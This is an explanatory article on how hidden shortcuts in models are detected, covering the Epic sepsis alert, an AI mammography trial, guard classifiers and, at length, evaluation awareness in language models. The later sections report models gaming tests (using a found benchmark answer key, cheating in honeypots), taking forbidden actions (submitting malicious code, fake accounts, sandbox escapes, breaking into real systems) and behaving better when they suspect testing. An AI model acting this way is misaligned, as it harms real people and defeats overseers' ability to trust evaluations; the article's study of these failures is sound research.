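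Natural faults could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. But the researchers also trained their models to deny the behaviour, whereas an X-ray classifier that recognises hospitals has not been trained to hide it. Auditors in these games also know that somebody may have planted a fault, and Adebayo and colleagues' participants did best when warned.

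The way researchers plant a fault also affects what we can learn from it. In CoinRun, they controlled only the coin's position, and ordinary training produced the wrong goal, much as it produces natural shortcuts. In the audits, they trained the unwanted behaviour directly. The CoinRun result is therefore better evidence about how faults arise, while the audits are better evidence about whether people can find a fault that a model conceals.

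Failures on planted faults are easier to interpret than successes. If a method misses an obvious tag or flags a sound model, there is little reason to trust it on a natural fault. A method that succeeds still needs a trial on natural data, followed by an independent check. Zhang and colleagues came close to providing this. Their detectives flagged COVIDx, and the network trained on it then failed at other hospitals. But they did not equalise the contrast and sharpness of the COVIDx images and retrain the network, so their results don't show how much of the failure those two shortcuts caused.

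## Evidence from systems in use

A model in daily use generates test data that nobody had to plant or edit. A hospital that runs an alert for a disease eventually learns which patients had it and can check whether the alerts helped. Such checks exposed a fault in a widely used alert for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States.

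### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a weighted formula that calculated a risk score from a patient's record several times an hour. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at one hospital that used the model tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), yet it raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so doctors would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

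Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the discrepancy to Epic's labels. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic's AUC correctly measured how well the model predicted when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is a different target concept from the disease itself.

Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The model raised about 38 alerts for every such patient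 it identified, and the researchers had cited the same 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, as a sign that it added little.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested directly whether the model was ahead of the doctors. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and gave each patient the highest score the model had produced up to a cutoff. They then moved the cutoff earlier:

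| Scores counted | AUC | Recall | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Clinicians counted as acting once they ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. When alerts were based only on scores from before that point, 5% were right, about the same as flagging patients at random.

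In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The orders go into the record, and antibiotics were one of the formula's inputs, so a rising score could mean only that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Chest drains had the same effect in X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the network did best on patients already being treated. Jenna Wiens, the sepsis study's corresponding author, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

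But an earlier cutoff also gives the model less data. The median record held 22 orders when clinicians began to act and 79 when the patient met the criteria. As a control, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they moved the cutoff earlier, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of the drop for Epic's model might have happened even if it had not relied on signs of clinicians' suspicion. The extra 0.06 is the better measure of that reliance, though it comes from one hospital and one comparison model.

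The scoring method may explain why the AUC was slightly below 0.5. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. A longer stay gives the model more chances to produce a high score.

### What Epic and the hospitals changed

Some hospitals turned the alerts off, and in others doctors learned to ignore them, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

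*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the new version did much better across 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians acted. The difference was at most 0.03 at any site, which is good evidence that the new model depends far less on doctors' orders. It still raises many false alarms: at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

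The labels in this study still depend partly on doctors. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody suspected are labeled as not having it, so the study can show that the model detects sepsis earlier than doctors do, but not that it finds patients they would miss altogether.

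As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Breast screening with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids some of these difficulties by comparing what happens to patients with and without the system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

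The table combines figures from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the medical reference service epocrates, and the expert panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
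| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer cancers between screenings, about 82 women compared with 93 in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. The trial supports the narrower conclusion it set out to test, that AI support is not meaningfully worse than two radiologists on this measure. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

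The difference in recall was significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found at or between screenings. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while cancers found between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening without AI support. Finding them early may have helped those women, or some of the cancers might never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

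### Which doubts a trial settles

A shortcut can raise a model's AUC, but it can raise the number of cancers found in a randomised trial only if it leads radiologists to real tumours. Random assignment also gives both groups about the same mix of ages, clinics and scanners, so differences in these are unlikely to explain the result. A hospital with similar patients, equipment and procedures has good reason to expect a similar benefit.

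The trial does not show which features the software relied on. If it relied on a cue that reliably accompanies tumours on Swedish equipment, it would have passed but could fail elsewhere. The radiologists may also have corrected many of the software's mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform alone.

A model can do well in a trial even when there is strong evidence that it relies on a shortcut. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, 2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary care or to care with a sepsis alert. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* identifies the alert as Epic's. The trial took place in 2019, before the overhaul. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the ordinary care group, and spent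 a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

The alert also went to a pharmacist, which may explain the benefit. Even if an alert only reflects what a doctor already suspects, it can still save time by notifying the person who prepares the drugs. Tarabichi told Contagion that validation studies measure how the model performs, whereas a trial tests whether a physician does better with it. This was a small trial in one emergency department, and results at other hospitals were less encouraging. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis in two Houston emergency departments came after its onset.

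Trials also take long enough for the product to change. Women joined the Swedish trial from April 2021, and the full results appeared in January 2026. The trial used version 1.7 of the software, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The trial's figures don't automatically apply to the update, even though it looks like an improvement, because the top score decided which mammograms got two readers in the trial.

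### Guard classifiers on real traffic

There is much less field evidence about the filters that screen requests to language models. The most informative published figures come from Anthropic and mainly concern how often a filter refuses requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a guard on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. The guard raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a month-long trial of a later system in shadow mode, in which the guard classifies real traffic without acting on it. A probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. So the system would have refused fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe passed on.

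Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the system wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic. A false-positive rate measured on test prompts may not hold for real users, so *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends measuring it on traffic like that of the deployed system.

Misses are much harder to count. If ten of every 100,000 prompts that a filter passes are harmful, reviewers who read 1,000 passed prompts at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one. Anthropic instead paired its refusal rate with results from people who tried to break the system. None of them found a jailbreak that could get detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is evidence about determined attackers, but it doesn't measure the share of real attacks that succeed.

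A miss rate would also go out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) compared a detector trained on one month of data with one retrained every week. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector trained once caught 98.0% of later jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.8%. The 98.0% figure has a margin of error of two percentage points, so the benefit of retraining could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

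### How use distorts the evidence

When people act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes that would show whether it was right. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this problem in hospitals. If a model correctly flags 100 patients and early treatment prevents the illness in 40 of them, those 40 will be recorded as false alarms, so more effective treatment makes the model look less accurate.

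The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the definition of sepsis, so the alert can help produce the sepsis label it predicted. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests that the effect was small. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have been the cleanest remedy, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

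Conditions can also change while a model is in use. When Covid-19 reached 24 American hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. The remaining patients were sicker, which would justify some of the increase, but the model may also have done worse on an unfamiliar disease. Alert counts can't show how much each cause contributed, and hospitals often don't collect anything better. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

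Monitoring is also a weaker argument for deployment when harms are rare or hidden. A patient whose sepsis the model missed usually becomes visibly ill in the same hospital. But someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model despite its filter has no reason to report it, and any harm may come much later. Even if monitoring caught every incident, a harm that happens on average once in ten years has about a 90% chance of not happening in the first year.

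## Models that can tell they are being tested

AI companies also test how a language model behaves before they release it, because monitoring often misses rare or hidden harms. A model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Testing an X-ray network on images from a new hospital can reveal that the network learned to recognise the old hospital. Testing a language model on new scenarios doesn't solve the problem of evaluation awareness, because the model may recognise those as tests too.

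### A shortcut that every test shares

Suppose a company wants its model to respect limits on what it may access. The model could instead have learned to respect those limits only when someone seems to be checking. It would behave the same way under either rule in every test it recognises, so adding more tests of this kind doesn't show which rule it learned.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose a measure of this problem:

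ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often a behaviour occurs under test-like conditions, and P_D is how often it occurs on the same tasks under ordinary-use conditions. In the paper's invented example, a model schemes (secretly works against its instructions) in 5% of tests, and its developer claims the rate in use is at most 10%. If test conditions lower the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false.

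The researchers also prove that an average over both kinds of conditions can't reveal the differential. One model might misbehave in every test and never in use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. With equal numbers of test and use conditions, both models average 50%. The proof is simple and doesn't show that real models differ this much between tests and use, but it does limit what a developer can conclude. A model that writes working malware in a test can write malware, whether or not it recognized the test. But without evidence about the differential, the developer can't infer from the test score how often the model would do so in use.

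A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in real use, a property that cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. These rates alone don't establish that the model behaves differently when tested.

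### Where the comparison fails

When a network relies on the side marker of an X-ray, researchers can swap or cover the marker, but almost anything can reveal to a language model that it is being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, as a test. The model guessed that the questions came from a benchmark because they were unusually specific, a cue that deleting one phrase would not have removed. It then worked out which benchmark it was, found the answer key and used it.

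In some tests, the cue that tells a model it is being tested is also the thing the tester wants to study. To find out whether a model would misuse a password, a tester has to leave one within reach, and a password left in the open is suspicious. Removing it would make the scenario more natural, but the tester could no longer measure whether the model would misuse it.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises with internet access deliberately enabled and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards disabled. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's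 project and used fake accounts to press for its approval.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases with a related cause. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real systems.

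So a tester can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model's score look too good. Believing that a situation is simulated also doesn't fully excuse Mythos 5's attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

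### Experiments that change recognition

To find out whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that recognition and keep the scenario the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this in their 2025 anti-scheming study. They trained models not to scheme and then put them in scenarios designed to elicit covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions fell sharply after the training, but the models also reasoned more about being tested.

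The researchers then altered that reasoning. Covert actions increased when they suppressed it and decreased when they introduced it. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that recognition accounted for at least part of the improvement, and the effect in both directions is good evidence for this. They also point out that a test with this reasoning removed still differs from ordinary use in many ways, so the experiment doesn't measure the rate of covert actions in ordinary use.

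Working out how much of an improvement comes from recognition takes four measurements. In this invented example, the figures are rates of covert action:

| | Recognition intact | Recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 12% |
| After training | 1% | 5% |

The headline improvement is nine points. It is seven when recognition is suppressed, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the model noticing the test. If the bottom right figure were 12% instead, the training would have taught the model only to behave well in tests. The bottom row alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because it shows only that recognition matters to the trained model.

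Suppressing what a model writes doesn't necessarily remove what it has worked out. Anthropic therefore also looks for unspoken recognition in a model's activations and suppresses it there, as Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, explains. In a common version of this technique, called steering, researchers find a direction v in the activations that separates test-like situations from ordinary ones, and subtract a multiple of it while the model runs:

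h′ = h − αv

Here h is the original list of activations and α sets the strength of the subtraction. Subtracting any large enough vector can damage a model, so a change in behaviour means little unless subtracting a random direction of the same size has a smaller effect.

According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. When the internal signals were suppressed, the model behaved slightly worse. The same kind of intervention increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

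This result makes some clean scores harder to interpret. AISI tested whether models would continue sabotaging research when the sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. Opus 4.7 may have been the safest of the four, but it was also the model whose deception rose most noticeably when Anthropic suppressed recognition of being tested. AISI lists rising evaluation awareness among the limits of its method.

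### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model broke out of sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) less often in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

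In 96% of runs in a pre-release evaluation by AISI, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The low rate could mean that Anthropic trained the model to respect limits, or that the model noticed it was being tested. A model that had improved only when it suspected a test could have produced the same score. Suppose the model suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios as well, and in the other 4% it broke the rules 39% of the time, as often as Mythos 5. Those few scenarios would add only 1.6 points to the overall rate, so the model could also break the rules in 1.6% of the scenarios it suspected and still score 3.1%. This is only an illustration, because the 96% comes from a different test, and considering that a scenario might be a test isn't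 the same as believing it is.

Some evidence favours better training. Anthropic acknowledged when it released Mythos 5 that the model had significant evaluation awareness, which it didn't always put into words, yet Mythos 5 still scored 39%. Recognising a test therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate. Opus 5.5 also did about as well as Mythos 5.2, although recognition seems to have influenced it less. Anthropic used interpretability tools to review transcripts of its automated audits and found that recognition had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of those from Mythos 5.2, 36% from Opus 5.5, 35% from Mythos 5.1 and 32% from Opus 5.

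As cheema objects, however, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A choice that recognition shaped might be a refusal to steal a password or a harmless remark about the scenario.

The most direct evidence for the other reading comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. The experiment used a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

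This shows that Fable 5.2 responds to being told about a test, at least in this environment. It doesn't show that the model recognizes a test unaided, and the added line may also have acted as a reminder to behave. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, which is consistent with some real improvement.

In the same post, peralice also reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, roughly a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. More worryingly, it cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. If that holds up, much of the improvement is confined to traps the model can recognise as traps. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

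Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed over a similar improvement in October. Models newer than Mythos 5 were much less likely to repeat its attack on the developer. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

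Anthropic could largely settle the question for Mythos 5.2 with the four-way comparison above, by running Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 on the same sandbox scenarios with the internal signals of recognition intact and suppressed. If Mythos 5.2 stayed near 3% with the signals suppressed, and a check confirmed that the suppression had worked, better training would be the likelier explanation. A rise towards 39% would suggest recognition, provided that suppressing random directions didn't cause the same rise. Splitting the existing results by whether the model voiced suspicion would take less work but be less informative, because the scenarios that arouse no suspicion may also offer less temptation.

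### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to build more realistic tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) recommends realistic tool responses and data, since inconsistencies can give a test away. Testers can check for realism by asking people to sort test transcripts from real ones. If people can do this easily, the test needs improvement, but even when they can't, the model may still notice details they miss.

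Building tests from real usage goes further. Anthropic found that recognition of being tested showed up in under 1% of real conversations, which is a reason to start from them. But the rate could rise above 1% once a tester adds a temptation to a replayed conversation, and there may be no real conversations to copy for the rare, high-stakes situations that matter most.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose making replay part of an audit. The auditor builds a version of each test task that resembles ordinary use, runs the same model on both versions, and measures the difference in its behavior. The auditor then removes suspected cues one at a time to see which ones matter. If nobody can build a credible everyday version of a task, the auditor reports that the difference is unknown and weakens the safety claim. So far the researchers have applied this framework only to incidents that companies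 had already published, and they have made no new measurements. The everyday version is also still a test, so a model that recognized both versions as tests would show no difference and appear consistent.

Developers can also try to train a model to behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic's published principles for Claude permit the model to mention that it suspects a test, but encourage it to behave as if the consequences may be real. Training a model to stop mentioning tests would be a mistake, because it could remove the visible sign that the model recognises a test without changing how it behaves. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that the same could happen to internal signs of recognition if developers train against the tools that detect them.

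Evidence from outside the planned tests can correct a misleading score, but it often arrives late. Before its release, Mythos 5 did about as well on Anthropic's behaviour tests as Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models. In September 2026, after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations became known, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Monitoring models in use could give earlier warning, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

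Outside evaluators of a company's model usually can't suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need access to the model's internals to run steering experiments like those on Mythos Preview, and that without that access, governments and independent testers may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

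## What published evaluations report, and what reporting standards ask

People who can't run their own experiments on a model must judge it by what its developers publish. To spot a possible shortcut, they need to know where the positive and negative examples came from, how the model performed on a data source left out of training and on important subgroups, and what a simple baseline would score. Several research teams have counted how often published evaluations include this information.

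### Medical studies and products

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed papers from January to early October 2020 that described machine-learning models for COVID-19 chest X-rays or CT scans. The search returned 2,212 papers, and the 319 that remained after full-text review were screened for adequate documentation. Deep-learning papers had to meet selected items from CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, and 215 of 254 failed. The most common failure, in 132 papers, was not explaining how the final model was chosen.

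Sixty-one papers passed the screening (62 in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). Forty-seven of the 61 had tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data, and 54 had a high risk of bias. One paper claimed an outside test but had used a dataset that included its training images. In several others the patients without COVID-19 were children, so a network could have done well by recognising a child's chest. Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

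The reviewers based that verdict on methods and documentation and did not rerun the models, so a badly documented network may still be sound. But *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) retested some of the models on data from several hospitals, and the results contradicted the original reports, many of which gave AUCs above 0.90.

Evidence is also limited for products on the market. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and three to a trial whose main outcome was one such as death, serious illness or daily functioning. The title claims more than the method can support. The researchers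 found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries and ran automated searches of PubMed, a database of medical papers, for published outcome studies, so they could have missed a trial that no summary linked to and that their search terms didn't pick up.

An earlier audit is more useful for someone looking for shortcuts. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the public summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023. The summaries omitted the number of test sites for 564 devices and the sample size for 368, and only 60 reported an assessment of bias across groups such as men and women. The companies may have told the FDA more, but a hospital can't tell from a summary that omits the number of sites whether the test images came from one site or several. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024)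 found similar gaps in the documentation of 14 medical AI products, which gave the source of the training data for five products and named the imaging devices for two. These details matter because hospitals and scanners were the confounders in the pneumonia and hip-fracture studies.

Independent studies of commercial radiology software often omit its performance for different patient groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) found 545 such studies. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 also gave the software's performance for those groups. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to do so.

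The researchers also calculated how low a subgroup's recall could be without contradicting the overall figure:

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

S is the overall recall, and x is the subgroup's share of the patients with the disease. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every missed patient belongs to the subgroup. If overall recall is 84% and women are 47% of those patients, recall for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of those patients, it could be zero.

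### Benchmarks for language models

A language model benchmark has construct validity if it measures the property in its name. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started from 46,114 papers at leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of these, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. The criterion was lenient, since a paper could meet it if its authors suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Two reviewers coding the same papers agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

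*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found further weaknesses. Of these benchmarks, 81% tested only risks that their makers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. Nearly all (94%) acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between degrees of harm, so most could count a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as one failure each.

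Testing for a risk defined in advance can be useful, as when HANS exposed BERT's reliance on shared words. The problem arises when a developer presents the result as a measure of general safety. The more worrying figure is therefore that only 34% of the benchmarks stated which risks they left out.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* rates the reliability of 26 language-model benchmarks from 0 to 1, based on 57 ways a benchmark can fail. The scores range from 0.115 to 0.706.

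### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise simply because a model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use their title for the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks allow it, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on a set of ordinary ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They standardised the scores and found the weighted combination along which the models differed most, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. A model's value on this combination was its capability score:

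capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

B is the table of standardised scores, with a row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A positive correlation in this table means that more capable models get better safety scores:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
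|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Social bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions without enough information | Social bias | −0.37 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology questions | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

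For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability, and recommend that makers of new benchmarks report how strongly they correlate with it.

A high correlation may mean that the benchmark measures ability rather than safety, or that more capable models really are safer in that respect. Either way, a company can't cite a larger model's higher score as evidence that its safety work succeeded. It would have to compare versions of the same model with and without that work. As the researchers acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't establish that a benchmark is valid, because a test that produced random scores would have one too.

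In a newer and broader study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks with the same stated subject ranked the models alike. Ability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not, especially those for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because a model that is biased in hiring need not be biased in storytelling. Even so, a good score on one bias benchmark is weak evidence of a good score on another.

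Two benchmarks were also more likely to rank models alike if they shared a scoring method than if they shared a subject. For example, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the refusal tests graded by a language model.

Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. The models' ranking on it was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. The results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

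Benchmarks for excessive refusal performed better. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, which supports reporting both rates.

### What the rules require

Medical journals and researchers have drawn up checklists for what a paper should contain. Collins, Moons and colleagues published one of these, TRIPOD+AI, in 2024 for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Authors have to describe their data sources, give the number of cases from each where applicable, explain how the test data differ from the training data, and report performance for key subgroups. They also have to report how performance varied between hospitals, but only if they examined this variation.

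CLAIM, by Mongan, Moy and Kahn (2020), has an item on external test data. Researchers who tested only on data from the training source can satisfy it by disclosing and justifying this. STARD-AI (2025), which covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, adds items on datasets, evaluation methods and fairness to an older checklist. None of the three requires a partial-input baseline.

For models in general, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the model card, a short document that states a model's intended use, describes its training and test data, and breaks down its results by relevant factors, such as groups of people or types of camera. Developers choose the factors, so a card can omit the one that matters.

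The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, because companies that sign its safety chapter agree to carry out evaluations as well as describe them. The evaluations must have internal validity (the result is correct for the test itself), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. Shortcuts undermine external validity, but the code doesn't prescribe a way to test for it, such as evaluating the model on left-out sources. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks.

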